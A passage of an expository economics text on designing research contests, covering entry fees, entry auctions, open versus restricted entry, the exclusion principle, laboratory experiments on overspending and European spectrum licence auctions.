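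For example, suppose each entrant expects to gain 40 from the sale if it is alone, 20 if there are two entrants and 10 if there are three, before paying its own cost. The seller wants to admit bidders, starting with the lowest cost, as long as the last one's gain covers its cost. A bidder with a cost of 21 can be the last one admitted only if it is alone, so it would bid 40 − 21 = 19. A bidder with a cost of 19 that ties for the last place would be one of two entrants, so it would bid only 20 − 19 = 1, far less than the bidder with the higher cost.

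A sponsor could instead ask firms for a separate bid for each possible number of places and then choose the number that suits it best. Giebe points out that firms can manipulate this choice. In the example with four firms and a participation cost of 6, the sponsor prefers two places to three by a margin of 1. With two places, the third most able firm is left out, and its bid of 27 sets the fee for the two winners. If it lowers that bid to 26.4, two places bring in less money and three become cheaper, so the sponsor admits three firms, including the one that lowered its bid.

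## When limiting entry backfires

Even an auction that reliably admits the two best firms gives the sponsor only two firms' ideas. In March 2000, by contrast, the Canadian mining company Goldcorp published all the geological data for one of its mines and offered $575,000 in prizes for the best proposals on where to drill. More than 1,400 people took part and identified or confirmed 110 targets, more than 80 percent of which yielded significant gold reserves. Körpeoğlu (2015), in *Innovation and Crowdsourcing Contests*, describes the case as an example of a sponsor that could use many good answers. The case doesn't prove that open entry was better, because nobody knows what a few invited firms would have found, but a theory of contests should be able to show when open entry would be better.

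### The value of many attempts

Terwiesch and Xu (2008) model the quality of each entry as the sum of luck, which may come from the judges' taste, and the return on the contestant's effort. Körpeoğlu's version adds luck in the research itself. An extra contestant makes the others less likely to win, which reduces their effort in Terwiesch and Xu's model. But the sponsor also gets another chance of a lucky result.

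Suppose the prize is 100 and an entry's quality, in points, is 10 times the natural logarithm of effort, plus luck that averages zero. Luck follows a Gumbel distribution, a bell-shaped curve with a longer upper tail. If the standard deviation of luck is about 13 points, contestants exert the same effort as in a lottery contest, an equivalence that Ryvkin and Drugov (2019) derive in *The shape of luck and competition in tournaments*. If the standard deviation doubles, effort has less influence on who wins, and each contestant exerts half as much.

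| Contestants | Effort of each | Average quality | Best quality | Effort of each, luck doubled | Average quality, luck doubled | Best quality, luck doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 32.2 | 39.1 | 12.5 | 25.3 | 39.1 |
| 5 | 16 | 27.7 | 43.8 | 8 | 20.8 | 53.0 |
| 20 | 4.75 | 15.6 | 45.5 | 2.4 | 8.7 | 68.6 |

As more contestants enter, average quality falls but the best entry improves. Going from two contestants to 20 raises the best entry by 6 points, or by 29 when luck varies twice as much. Terwiesch and Xu therefore recommended open entry for sponsors that want one excellent result, but not for those that care about average quality.

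Körpeoğlu proves more generally that open entry is best if luck varies enough, whatever the distribution of luck and however many entries the sponsor will use. Doubling the spread of luck doubles what the sponsor gains from an extra attempt. In the example, each contestant's effort still falls by the same number of points when the field grows, so the gain exceeds the loss once the spread is large enough.

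Open entry is worthwhile at lower levels of uncertainty if the sponsor can use several entries, as Goldcorp could. The same is true if each additional unit of effort is harder to supply than the last, because contestants then cut their effort less when more rivals enter. Körpeoğlu contrasts Goldcorp with the contest to design the 2014 World Cup emblem, where the organisers needed only one winner and invited just 25 Brazilian agencies.

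Adding contestants does not always reduce each one's effort. A little more effort changes the outcome only if a contestant would otherwise have tied with its best rival. With more rivals, the best of them is likely to be luckier. If luck has an upper limit and is usually just below it, a larger field makes close finishes more common, so extra effort is more likely to decide who wins. In one of Körpeoğlu's examples, where quality again depends on the logarithm of effort, each contestant makes 60 percent more effort with five contestants than with two. Open entry can then raise even the average quality of entries.

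Heavy-tailed luck has the opposite effect on effort, because the luckiest rival is often so far ahead that a little more effort makes no difference. Ryvkin and Drugov show that total effort can then fall as the field grows, which does not happen in the lottery contest. For example, suppose that doubling any level of luck cuts the chance of exceeding it to a quarter, and that the cost of effort rises with its square. Going from two contestants to five then cuts total effort by 31 percent. The best result still improves, because the luckiest of five contestants has on average 52 percent more luck than the luckiest of two. A sponsor looking for a rare breakthrough should therefore admit more contestants, as in Ozdenoren and Erkurt's model, while one that wants the most total effort may have to admit fewer.

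### Evidence from programming contests

Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti (2015), in *Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments*, studied how individual performance changes with the number of rivals, using data from TopCoder, a company that runs online programming contests. Programmers had 75 minutes to solve three problems, and their scores depended on speed and correctness. TopCoder divided those who signed up for an event into virtual rooms of at most 20 people, and the top two in each room won cash prizes, averaging $110.

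The company assigned programmers to rooms at random. Each room held at most 20 people, and the company used as few rooms as possible, so the number in each room depended on how many people entered. Programmers faced more or fewer rivals by chance, which lets the study separate the effect of competition from differences between the people who enter large and small contests. The study covers 2,775 programmers in 755 contests between 2005 and 2007, with 15 to 20 people in each room.

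When the number of programmers in a room rose from 17 to 19, the scores of the least skilled barely changed, those of the moderately skilled fell, and only the most skilled scored higher. The programmers who improved account for about 5 percent of the observations.

Theory predicts this pattern when contestants differ in ability. In the earlier example of an all-pay auction for a prize of 100, with abilities between 0 and 1, a contestant with ability 1 exerts effort of 50 against one rival and 66.7 against two. A contestant with ability 0.5 cuts its effort from 12.5 to 8.3, and one with ability 0.1 hardly tries either way. Körpeoğlu explains that an extra rival lowers everyone's chance of winning but also raises the likely ability of the runner-up, whom the winner must beat. The most able contestants expect to win, so the stronger runner-up matters more to them.

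Terwiesch and Xu concluded that when contestants differ in expertise, they all reduce their effort as more contestants enter. Körpeoğlu found a mistake in their solution. In one example with ten contestants, their formula gives one contestant an effort of 0.75, but if the others followed the formula, that contestant would do best with 0.25. With the correct solution, open entry is best in more cases than Terwiesch and Xu had thought.

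Boudreau and colleagues then fitted a theoretical model to the scores and used it to simulate larger changes. Going from 14 programmers in a room to 25 would lower the average score by 41 points, compared with an average of 271 in the data, and raise the highest score by 386. Putting more programmers in each room also leaves fewer rooms and fewer prizes. If TopCoder increased each prize in proportion to the size of the room, the average would rise by 113 points and the highest score by 1,096.

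The random assignment provides good evidence for the direction of these effects, but their size is much less certain. Some of the simulated rooms are smaller than any in the data, and others are larger. The model also puts no ceiling on scores, although the three problems were most commonly worth 1,750 points in total. Every real room had at least 15 people, so the study can't show what happens when a sponsor admits three firms instead of two.

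In an earlier study of the same platform, Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011) looked at whole contests instead of individuals. They found that adding competitors widened the range of solutions, especially when it was more uncertain how to solve the problem. Together, the two studies support open entry for a sponsor that will use only the best result, at least when each attempt takes little time and money.

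TopCoder avoids choosing between open and restricted entry. Anyone can join, but the company splits programmers into two divisions by skill and limits how many rivals each one faces. A sponsor that copied this would have to award prizes in every group, which is easy when a prize is $110 and much harder when it is a contract to build an aircraft.

### What contestants learn from admission

When a sponsor admits only the best applicants, those who get in learn something about themselves and their rivals. Sun and colleagues and *Optimal Contest Design with Entry Restriction* reach opposite conclusions about how that knowledge affects effort. In both papers, the sponsor can rank all the registered contestants by ability and admits the best few without revealing their order. Those admitted then compete in an all-pay auction.

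Sun and colleagues favour admitting everyone, because contestants on a shortlist learn that their rivals are strong and so make less effort. *Optimal Contest Design with Entry Restriction* favours a shortlist of two and a single prize to maximise the highest individual effort. The papers differ in how they calculate what a contestant should believe once it learns it has been shortlisted.

Suppose three contestants register, with abilities equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the organiser admits the best two. For a contestant with ability 0.5, the chance before admission is one in four that both rivals are weaker, one in two that only one is stronger, and one in four that both are stronger. Admission rules out the last case, so the contestant's chance of being the best rises from one in four to one in three.

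Sun and colleagues' formula gives a chance of only one in five. They correctly treat the rival's admission as a sign that the rival is strong, but they treat the contestant's own admission as uninformative about its rivals. This must be wrong, because admission rules out only a case in which the contestant was not the best. *Optimal Contest Design with Entry Restriction* accounts for both admissions. In that paper too, the remaining rival is likely to be stronger than a typical registrant, with an average ability of 0.61 instead of 0.5 in this example, but the contestant now has only one rival to beat.

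The difference reverses the effect on effort. For a prize of 100, the two approaches give:

| Ability | Effort if all three enter | Effort if the best two enter | The same, with Sun and colleagues' beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.3 | 15.1 | 6.0 |
| 1 | 66.7 | 77.3 | 61.4 |

A contestant with ability 1 learns nothing useful from being admitted, since it was certain to get in and would have had to beat the better of its two rivals anyway. It works harder because contestants of moderate ability work harder. With the correct beliefs, restricting the field to two raises the expected highest effort from 33.3 to 42.5 and total effort from 50 to 62.1.

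The advantage grows with the number of registrants, and for the highest individual effort it grows roughly in proportion to the logarithm of that number. An organiser that wants the most total effort should usually admit more than two contestants and divide the prize money equally among everyone admitted except the last-place finisher. With many registrants, however, it should never admit more than about 31.6 percent of them, however their abilities are distributed.

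The information that admission conveys is therefore not a good reason to let everyone in. But the case for a shortlist is also weak, because it assumes an all-pay auction, where luck plays no part. The most able contestant wins whether or not the weaker ones take part, so the organiser loses nothing by excluding them. In Terwiesch and Xu's model, by contrast, any of the excluded contestants might have produced the best result.

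The organiser must also know the ranking before the contest starts. If it doesn't, it could use an entry auction instead, but only if better firms bid more and do not distort their bids to influence their rivals (see "Auctioning the places").

### Barring the strongest firm

A sponsor that can rank the firms might even do better to exclude the best one. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1993) discovered this effect, which economists call the exclusion principle, in *Rigging the lobbying process*. They showed that when lobbyists compete for a political favour, a politician who wants the largest total contributions may gain by excluding those who value it most.

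It applies to an all-pay auction in which the firms know how much each of them values winning. The strongest firm values the prize at v₁ and the next strongest at v₂. In a research tournament, where the prize is the same for everyone, differences in these values can represent differences in cost. If effort is measured in units of research instead of money, a firm whose research costs twice as much per unit behaves as if the prize were worth half as much.

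Gale and Stegeman (1994), in *Exclusion in All-Pay Auctions*, set out the equilibrium. The second firm will never make an effort above v₂, so the strongest doesn't need to either. The strongest firm picks its effort at random between 0 and v₂, which averages v₂/2. The second firm competes only with probability v₂/v₁, and when it does, it also averages v₂/2. Any weaker firms stay out. Total effort averages

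v₂(1 + v₂/v₁)/2.

If three firms have values of 100, 50 and 50, the strongest makes an average effort of 25 and one of the others averages 12.5, for a total of 37.5. If the sponsor bars the strongest firm, the other two make an average total effort of 50. The average highest effort also rises, from 29.2 to 33.3. Because the two weaker firms are equal, other equilibria exist when the strongest takes part, but Gale and Stegeman note that total effort is below 50 in those too.

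Exclusion helps here because the strongest firm discourages its rivals without working very hard itself. Exclusion backfires if the remaining firms are badly matched. With values of 100, 60 and 20, total effort is 48 when the strongest firm takes part and 13.3 when it doesn't. A sponsor therefore needs to know the strength of at least the top three firms to decide whether to exclude one.

Charging for entry will not keep out the strongest firm if it is willing to pay the most. In the all-pay auction, the strongest firm expects a profit of v₁ − v₂ and the others expect nothing. With values of 100, 50 and 50, the strongest firm would pay up to 50 to compete against either rival, while neither rival would pay anything to compete against it. An entry auction in which bids reflect these values therefore always admits the strongest firm, even though the sponsor would like to exclude it.

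An entry fee removes the wrong firms. If the sponsor charges 10 and the firms see who has entered before they choose their effort, the two weaker ones stay out, and the strongest takes the prize without doing any research. If they cannot see each other's entry decisions, one of the weaker firms still enters 40 percent of the time at the same fee, but total effort falls from 37.5 to 24. To benefit from exclusion, the sponsor would have to bar the strongest firm by name.

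### Handicaps and luck

Gale and Stegeman argue that a sponsor should handicap the strongest firm instead of excluding it. The strongest firm would win only if it beat every rival by a set margin, and otherwise the prize would go to the best of the others. If the margin is just under v₁ − v₂, the strongest firm still finds it worthwhile to compete. It adds the margin to the effort it would have made without the handicap, and its rivals behave as before. With values of 100, 50 and 50, total effort rises from 37.5 to almost 87.5, compared with 50 if the sponsor bars the strongest firm.

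They prove that a sponsor using the best margin should never bar the strongest firm, though it may gain by barring others. With values of 100, 60 and 20, total effort under the handicap is almost 88 if all three firms can enter, and almost 92 if the sponsor bars the middle firm and raises the margin. The weakest firm then provides just enough competition to justify the handicap. *Lottery versus All-Pay Auction Contests* likewise finds that the exclusion principle no longer applies once an organiser can choose rules that favour some contestants over others.

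A handicap suits a politician collecting contributions better than a sponsor buying research. Gale and Stegeman assume that the organiser does not care who wins, but a research sponsor might have to accept an inferior design because the best one did not beat it by the required margin. The sponsor would also have to prove how much better one design was than another, which an ordinary tournament does not require.

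Luck removes the reason for exclusion more simply. *Lottery versus All-Pay Auction Models of Lobbying* (Fang, 2002) shows that the exclusion principle does not apply to lottery contests. The table compares total effort in lottery contests and all-pay auctions without handicaps.

| Firms' values | All-pay auction, all may enter | All-pay auction, strongest barred | Lottery contest, all may enter | Lottery contest, strongest barred |
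|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 50, 50 | 37.5 | 50 | 40 | 25 |
| 100, 60, 20 | 48 | 13.3 | 37.5 | 15 |

In a lottery contest, a weaker firm can win even when the strongest firm makes more effort, so a strong rival discourages it less than in a contest where the highest effort always wins. If three firms value the prize at 100, 50 and 50, the strongest makes an effort of 24 and the others make 8 each. If the sponsor bars the strongest, the other two raise their effort to 12.5 each, which replaces only 9 of the 24 units lost.

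## What laboratory experiments found

All these results assume that contestants calculate their best effort exactly and expect their rivals to do the same. Economists have tested this by having students compete for small cash prizes in a laboratory. The students usually respond to fees in the direction theory predicts, but they spend far more than predicted and often pay more to enter than a place in the tournament is worth.

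### Six fees in a lottery contest

Duffy and colleagues tested their theory of a flat fee on 120 undergraduates at the University of California, Irvine. The students competed for 100 points in lottery contests, 48 of them in groups of two and 72 in groups of three. Each student played six rounds against changing rivals, with fees of 0, 11, 25, 40, 70 and 110. In every round a student received 120 points plus the fee, and could keep all of it by staying out. Entrants paid the fee and then chose an effort between 0 and 120, without knowing how many others had entered. One randomly drawn round counted for payment at 10 cents a point, so the prize was worth $10.

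| Group size | Fee | Entry, predicted | Entry, observed | Effort per entrant, predicted | Effort per entrant, observed | Fees plus effort, predicted | Fees plus effort, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 100% | 90% | 25 | 43.5 | 50 | 78.0 |
| 2 | 11 | 100% | 88% | 25 | 46.9 | 72 | 101.3 |
| 2 | 25 | 100% | 73% | 25 | 43.4 | 100 | 99.8 |
| 2 | 40 | 80% | 60% | 20 | 43.3 | 96 | 100.6 |
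| 2 | 70 | 40% | 50% | 10 | 39.4 | 64 | 109.4 |
| 2 | 110 | 0% | 19% | 0 | 53.7 | 0 | 61.4 |
| 3 | 0 | 100% | 82% | 22 | 41.6 | 66 | 102.3 |
| 3 | 11 | 100% | 81% | 22 | 44.1 | 99 | 133.1 |
| 3 | 25 | 70% | 71% | 21.4 | 42.4 | 97.4 | 143.2 |
| 3 | 40 | 50% | 69% | 18.1 | 39.2 | 87.2 | 164.9 |
| 3 | 70 | 22% | 44% | 9.6 | 36.1 | 52.6 | 141.5 |
| 3 | 110 | 0% | 18% | 0 | 42.6 | 0 | 82.6 |

Entry fell as the fee rose, but more gradually than predicted. Fewer students than predicted entered at low fees, and more at high ones. Almost a fifth paid the fee of 110, which was more than the prize, so they were certain to lose money. Results at the two extremes are weak evidence against the theory, because when it predicts that everyone or no one will enter, any mistake moves entry away from the prediction. The fees in between are a better test, and there entry was mostly higher than predicted. In groups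 of three, 69 percent entered at a fee of 40 and 44 percent at a fee of 70, compared with predictions of 50 and 22 percent. The main exception was the fee of 40 in groups of two, where entry was lower than predicted.

Effort was significantly above the prediction at every fee and hardly changed with the fee. In groups of two, predicted effort fell from 25 to 10 as the fee rose from 0 to 70, but actual effort fell only from 43.5 to 39.4. Effort rose slightly when the fee went from 0 to 11 because the fee kept out students who made little effort. Students who entered the free contest but not the one costing 11 had spent an average of only 11.5 in groups of two and 20.9 in groups of three.

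In groups of three, the fee that raised the most revenue was 40, not the predicted 11. In groups of two it was 70, although it did not raise significantly more, in statistical terms, than fees of 11, 25 and 40. In groups of three, a fee of 11 was still better than 40 for a sponsor that wants research, because the higher fee cut total effort from 106 to 82 while increasing fee income from 27 to 83. The predicted fall in effort was much steeper, from 67 to 27.

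### Unequal contestants

*An Experimental Analysis of Rent Seeking under Varying Competitive Conditions* (Anderson and Stafford, 2003) varied the number of contestants, their costs and whether they paid an entry fee. Students played a lottery contest and learned who had entered before choosing their effort. As predicted, the fee reduced entry and spending, and spending rose with the number of competitors. However, far fewer students entered than the theory predicts.

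Unequal costs also reduced entry, but they did not generally reduce spending, although theory predicts that they should. The predicted effect is fairly small. If one of two contestants for a prize of 100 has twice the unit cost of the other, they should together spend 44.4, compared with 50 if their costs were equal. Heavy overspending could easily hide a difference of that size, but this is probably not the whole explanation, because *Heterogeneity in Rent-Seeking Contests with Multiple Stages* (2013) reports that cost differences increased spending in an elimination contest. If weaker firms also compete harder than theory predicts, stronger firms will make less profit, and a sponsor will not be able to charge them as much for entry as Fullerton and McAfee's formulas suggest.

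Hammond and colleagues tested entry fees that the organiser adds to the prize. Pairs of students with private abilities competed in an all-pay auction with a fee of zero, the fee predicted to maximise total effort, or three times that fee. Effort was highest at the predicted fee. This is the clearest support for the theory of how a fee screens out weak contestants, but testing only three widely spaced fees cannot show precisely which fee is best. In the earlier example, the best fee is about 77, but any fee between 50 and 100 works almost as well. An experiment that compared only 0, 77 and 231 would therefore probably favour 77 even if the true optimum were some distance away.

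Contestants in these experiments chose a number and paid for it. *Entry into Winner-Take-All and Proportional-Prize Contests* (Cason, Masters and Sheremeta, 2010) used real work instead. In its experiment, 93 students at Purdue University added up sets of five two-digit numbers for five minutes at a time. In the main sessions, 69 of them chose between earning $0.40 per correct answer and entering a contest against three others for $20. In half the contests the best score won the full $20, and in the other half the four contestants shared it in proportion to their scores. The rivals were students from earlier sessions, and their scores at the fixed rate of pay appeared on the screen before each decision. Entering a contest meant giving up the $0.40 per answer, which works like an entry fee that is higher for students who are better at adding.

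| Rivals | Entered when the winner took all | Entered when contestants shared the prize |
|---|---|---|
| A weaker group | 91% | 93% |
| A stronger group | 25% | 43% |
| A group with a "superstar" | 7% | 51% |
| All | 41% | 62% |

The superstars had solved 22 problems on average at the fixed rate, while a typical student solved fewer than 10. One such rival kept almost everybody out of the winner-take-all contest. As theory predicts, mostly the weaker students stayed away, and those who entered solved 12.7 problems on average, compared with 11.7 in the shared-prize contest. The shared-prize contest drew more entrants and produced 40 percent more correct answers. But when the work of students who chose the fixed rate is included, the totals were almost the same, at 2,517 and 2,580.

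Strong rivals affected who entered, but entrants' scores did not depend on their rivals' abilities or on the form of the prize. In a task like this, most of the discouragement may occur when people decide whether to enter, so a fee or a shortlist would have less effect on each contestant's effort than the models suggest. However, five minutes of arithmetic leaves little room to hold back, whereas a firm can decide how many engineers to assign to a project.

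The students entered too often. Cason and colleagues estimated that 36 percent of entries were mistakes, because the student could have expected to earn more at the fixed rate, compared with only 8.5 percent of decisions to stay out. Riyanto, Yang and Zhu, in *All-pay contests with unordered cost asymmetry*, also found that the weakest contestants took part more than they should have. A fee that should exclude weak contestants may therefore let some in.

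### Telling contestants how many have entered

In theory, total effort in a lottery contest is the same whether or not entrants know how many rivals they face. Boosey and colleagues tested this with 216 students at Florida State University, in fixed groups of six that played about 40 rounds for a prize of 120 points. Students could either enter a round or stay out and receive a fixed payment of 6 or 48 points. Half the groups learned the number of entrants before choosing their effort, and the other half never learned it. The table gives averages for the last 15 rounds, when the students had plenty of experience. Total effort is the average for a group of six.

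| Payment given up | Number of entrants | Entry, predicted | Entry, observed | Effort per entrant, predicted | Effort per entrant, observed | Total effort, predicted | Total effort, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Disclosed | 77% | 57% | 19.9 | 35.4 | 92 | 122 |
| 6 | Secret | 77% | 48% | 19.9 | 44.6 | 92 | 128 |
| 48 | Disclosed | 23% | 37% | 20.5 | 45.7 | 29 | 102 |
| 48 | Secret | 23% | 36% | 20.5 | 28.9 | 29 | 62 |

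Disclosing the number of entrants made no significant difference to total effort when entry was cheap, but when entry was expensive, it raised total effort by about 65 percent. This is surprising, because 34 of the 35 students who learned that they were the only entrant spent nothing. The extra effort came from small contests. Students who knew they had only one rival spent almost 70 points each, more than twice the predicted 30. With an even chance of winning 120 points, each could expect to lose about 10, on top of the 48 they had already given up. Students who did not know the number of rivals spent less, presumably because they might have been alone.

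A sponsor that charges a high fee and wants a lot of research should therefore announce the number of entrants. The experiment may exaggerate the benefit, because students who weren't told the number didn't learn it even after a round was over, whereas firms in an industry would usually find out eventually.

### Research by random draws

Overspending was much smaller when the contest looked more like research. Fullerton and colleagues tested Taylor's tournament in 1999 with 103 students at the University of New Mexico. In each period a student could pay for a random number between 0 and 999 or stop, and the student in the group with the highest number at the end won the prize. The five versions of the tournament differed in the number of contestants, the number of periods and the prize.

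Most students appeared to follow a stopping rule, as Taylor predicted, though some stopped too early and others too late. The average winning number and research spending relative to the prize always differed between versions in the predicted direction. Students made slightly fewer draws than predicted in every version except the one with many contestants and many periods, where they overspent.

The number of periods mattered because it limited how much the keenest students could spend. In two periods they could not spend enough to offset the students who did very little, but with more periods they could, and total spending rose above the prediction. A deadline therefore protects contestants from their own overspending as well as from competition. One reason for caution about the good fit is that the estimates of the students' stopping rules left out rounds in which a student made no draws,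 which may have been decisions not to enter.

The same four researchers later replaced the fixed prize with an auction held after the research was complete (Fullerton, Linster and colleagues, 2002, *Using Auctions To Reward Tournament Winners*). Each contestant offered its innovation at a price, and the sponsor considered both quality and price. Suppose two firms have designs worth 100 and 70 to the sponsor, and both know this. The firm with the better design can win by asking for just under 30, since its rival has already paid for its research and would accept almost nothing. In the experiments, the auction generally reduced the sponsor's prize payments. It could therefore help a sponsor that cannot charge for entry, because it recovers some of the winner's profit after the research instead of before it, though the sponsor must be able to compare quality with price.

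### Why contestants overspend

Simple mistakes explain students' entry decisions better than their effort. A student who chose at random would enter half the time, so mistakes raise entry when it should be rare and lower it when it should be common. Boosey and colleagues fitted a model in which people choose better options more often than worse ones. The model predicts entry of about 53 percent when staying out pays 6 and 36 percent when staying out pays 48, close to the observed rates. At the higher payment, it predicts an effort of about 51 whether or not students know the number of entrants, but those who did not know spent only 28.9.

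They explain effort under disclosure by adding two motives. Students enjoy winning for its own sake, and those who gave up a sure payment to enter try harder because they would regret entering if they lost. The model fits well and roughly predicted the behaviour of 54 further students who gave up a payment of 16. But the estimates imply that the pleasure of beating a single rival was worth nearly twice the prize, which is believable when the prize for a round is worth $2. Every contest had the same prize, so we cannot tell from the data whether this pleasure grows with the stakes. If it doesn't, it would hardly matter in a competition for a billion-dollar contract.

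Some of the overspending may also come from poor calculation. Duffy and colleagues gave their students four short puzzles, each with an answer that seems obvious but is wrong. Students who solved at least three cut their effort by about 27 points when the fee rose from 0 to 70, while the rest cut theirs by only 2. The higher scorers spent roughly what theory predicts at the higher fee, but they too overspent when entry was free. They were no better than the other students at deciding whether to enter.

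Students who described themselves as willing to take risks entered more often and spent more. Everyone in this experiment had the same ability, so a higher fee could select only for traits like this one. When abilities differ, a fee may still admit some contestants because they are willing to take risks rather than because they are good at research.

### Setting a fee when contestants overspend

Overspending reduces the profit that an entry fee is supposed to collect. In Duffy and colleagues' experiment, students in groups of three spent a total of 102.3 even when entry was free, so a place was worth slightly less than zero on average, compared with the predicted 11.1. In groups of two, a place was worth at most 12, about half the predicted 25.

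Participants still paid to enter, so the organiser's revenue could exceed the prize. At a fee of 40 in groups of three, fees and effort totalled 164.9 points. The prize could return at most 100 of these, so entrants lost at least 31 points each on average. Duffy and colleagues conclude that the theoretical fee might be a lower bound for the most profitable fee.

This advice suits an organiser that will never see the same contestants again. The students in the experiments faced each fee only once and received new points every round, so nobody could go bankrupt. A military buyer, however, needs its suppliers to come back. Fullerton and colleagues warn that long tournaments with many competitors could drive firms out of business, leaving fewer to do research. If firms overspend on research but learn from their accounts what a place in the tournament is worth, the theoretical fee will be too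 high, and some of the firms the sponsor wanted will stay away.

People only partly correct these mistakes with experience. In Boosey and colleagues' experiment, the chance that a student entered fell by about 0.4 percentage points a round before levelling off. In the last 15 rounds, students who gave up 48 points to enter still earned significantly less than those who stayed out, and average effort still exceeded the prediction in every version.

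A sponsor can therefore rely more on the theory's predictions about the direction of an effect than on those about its size. Higher fees reduced entry in every experiment that compared different fees, and strong rivals kept weaker contestants out. But the fee at which the last contestant leaves, or at which revenue peaks, depends on how much contestants spend after entering, and in lottery contests they spend far more than the theory predicts. It is also hard to predict whether entry will be too high or too low. Anderson and Stafford's students entered much too rarely, while Morgan, Orzen and Sefton's, who could see each entry as it happened, entered too often for a small prize and too rarely for a large one.

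### From students to firms

Firms have reasons to behave more as the theory predicts than the students in these experiments did. They can hire people to do the calculations, and firms that keep losing money eventually close. Firms also risk far more than the $20 or so that students typically took home, so they have more reason to think carefully.

There is some evidence that people overspend on competition outside the laboratory too. Boosey and colleagues cite research on excessive entry and investment by entrepreneurs. They also cite a survey in which 26 percent of male athletes in the top division of US college sport said their families expected them to turn professional or compete in the Olympics, although only about 3 percent do. They describe this evidence as indirect. It is also weaker than it looks, because most contestants lose even when everyone has judged the odds correctly, so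 a high failure rate doesn't show that entering was a mistake.

None of these experiments sold places in a contest by auction. An auction would not correct the contestants' mistakes. If firms overestimate their chances as the students did, the places may go to the most optimistic bidders, who will have paid too much before their research begins.

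## Auctions of licences and bidding rights in other industries

From the sixteenth to the eighteenth century, Dutch authorities often sold the posts of postmaster, clerk, broker and porter to the highest bidder. Governments now auction airport landing rights, fairground pitches and sites for motorway petrol stations, according to *Een prijs van veilen* (2002), an article in ESB by the economists Theo Offerman and Jan Potters. The largest sums have come from radio spectrum, the frequencies that mobile-phone networks use. These sales offer some evidence of what firms do after paying heavily for the right to compete.

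### The sunk-cost argument and the replies to it

After Germany auctioned frequencies for 5G networks, operators complained that the money they paid could have built about 50,000 mobile sites, as TechRadar's *Expensive spectrum puts European 5G at risk* reports. Most economists would answer that the payment is a sunk cost, which the firm can't recover whatever it does next. Suppose a new mast costs €100,000 and will bring in €120,000. The operator gains €20,000 by building it, whether its licence was free or cost €1 billion. Likewise, if a higher price would increase profit, the operator would have charged it even with a free licence.

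The argument applies only once a firm has paid. Gruber (2002) counts licence fees among the fixed costs that a firm must cover to be in the market. Suppose a network costs 10 to build, and each firm would earn 30 in a market with two firms, 18 with three, 12 with four and less than 10 with five. Four firms enter if licences are free, but only three if the government charges 5. Customers may pay more because they have fewer firms to choose from. An auction of four licences would avoid this problem if firms forecast their earnings correctly, since none would bid more than 2.

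A second reply is that operators can borrow only so much. An operator that can raise only 100 and spends 60 on a licence has 40 left for masts, however profitable more masts would be. The trade-press article *Do high spectrum prices damage investment incentives and increase consumer prices?* reports that many of Europe's largest operators became heavily indebted after the auctions of third-generation (3G) licences. Their share prices fell, which made it harder to raise money for investment. A careful firm would allow for this and bid less, but it can still run short of money if investors lose confidence after the auction.

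Auctions may also change which firms enter a market. Where future profits are uncertain, the firm that minds risk least will pay the most for a licence. Janssen and Karamychev (2007), in *Selection effects in auctions for monopoly rights*, show that this firm sets a higher price than an average firm would. If firms choose how much to produce instead of what to charge, it produces more, so selecting risk-takers doesn't always hurt customers. In *Auctions, aftermarket competition, and risk attitudes* (2009), they find that when several firms win licences and compete, the effect on prices is stronger and the effect on quantities is weaker.

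A firm that expects to avoid a price war will bid more for a licence than one that expects a price war. An auction might therefore select the firms most inclined to collude, even if paying for the licence doesn't change how any firm behaves.

### An experiment on prices after an auction

Offerman and Potters (2006), in *Does Auctioning of Entry Licences Induce Collusion?*, tested the sunk-cost argument in the laboratory. In the main comparison, which they had described in ESB, 80 people took part in groups of four. Each market had room for two sellers, who had the same costs and chose their own prices. Participants first practised for ten periods to learn roughly what a place in the market was worth. In ten groups, the two highest bidders in an auction then won the places, and in the other ten a lottery assigned them.

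During practice, the average price in both sets of groups moved towards 60, the price that game theory predicts. In the groups that then held an auction, the average price rose afterwards and was higher than in the groups that had used a lottery. The markets were otherwise identical, so the way of allocating places must explain the difference.

Offerman and Potters suggest that people who have just paid a lot for a licence start with a loss and take more risk to recover it. Charging a high price is risky because a rival that charges less takes many of the customers, but both sellers earn more if both charge high prices. Sellers who colluded in this way made more profit on average, though their profits varied more. Competition returned as the losses shrank.

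Their earlier working paper, *Does Auctioning of Entry Licences Affect Consumers Prices?* (2000), instead attributed the higher prices mainly to sellers who added the entry payment to their costs and then applied a mark-up. It found that the selection of collusive sellers mattered less. The published study makes the mark-up explanation less likely, because auctions raised prices when sellers had a rival but not when each was a monopolist. A monopolist using a mark-up rule would have raised its price too, whereas collusion requires a rival.

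Offerman and Potters point out that the experiment leaves out the main advantage of an auction. The sellers all had the same costs, so the auction could not select efficient firms that would have charged less.

### The European auctions of 2000

Six European countries auctioned 3G licences in 2000. Britain and Germany raised $80 billion between them, more than 2 percent of their GDP, but other countries raised far less per person. The revenue figures below come from *What Really Matters in Auction Design* (Klemperer, 2002), and the countries are listed in the order of their auctions.

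| Country | Existing operators | Licences | Revenue per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 4 | 5 | over €600 |
| Netherlands | 5 | 5 | €170 |
| Germany | 4 | 6 | over €600 |
| Italy | 4 | 5 | €240 |
| Austria | 4 | 6 | €100 |
| Switzerland | 3 | 4 | €20 |

Klemperer mainly blames auction designs that kept bidders away or helped them collude. Investors also became more doubtful about the value of spectrum during the year, but that cannot explain the Dutch result, because the Dutch auction took place between the British and German ones.

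In the Netherlands, only six firms competed for five licences. One, Telfort, threatened to sue another, Versatel, if it kept bidding. The government did not investigate, Versatel withdrew, and the sale raised less than 30 percent of the forecast. Switzerland began with nine bidders for four licences but let them form joint bids at the last minute. In the week before the auction, the number of bidders fell to four, and they paid only the minimum price. In Austria, the largest operator announced beforehand that it would be satisfied with two of the twelve blocks if its five rivals did the same. Each of the six firms won two blocks for little more than the minimum.

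These were ascending auctions, in which the price rises until enough bidders drop out. A weak firm has little reason to pay the cost of taking part, because a stronger one can always outbid it. With sealed bids, a strong firm bids below its maximum to try to get a lower price, so a weaker one has some chance of winning. Klemperer therefore proposes an "Anglo-Dutch" auction, in which the price for a single licence rises until two bidders remain and each then makes a final sealed offer.

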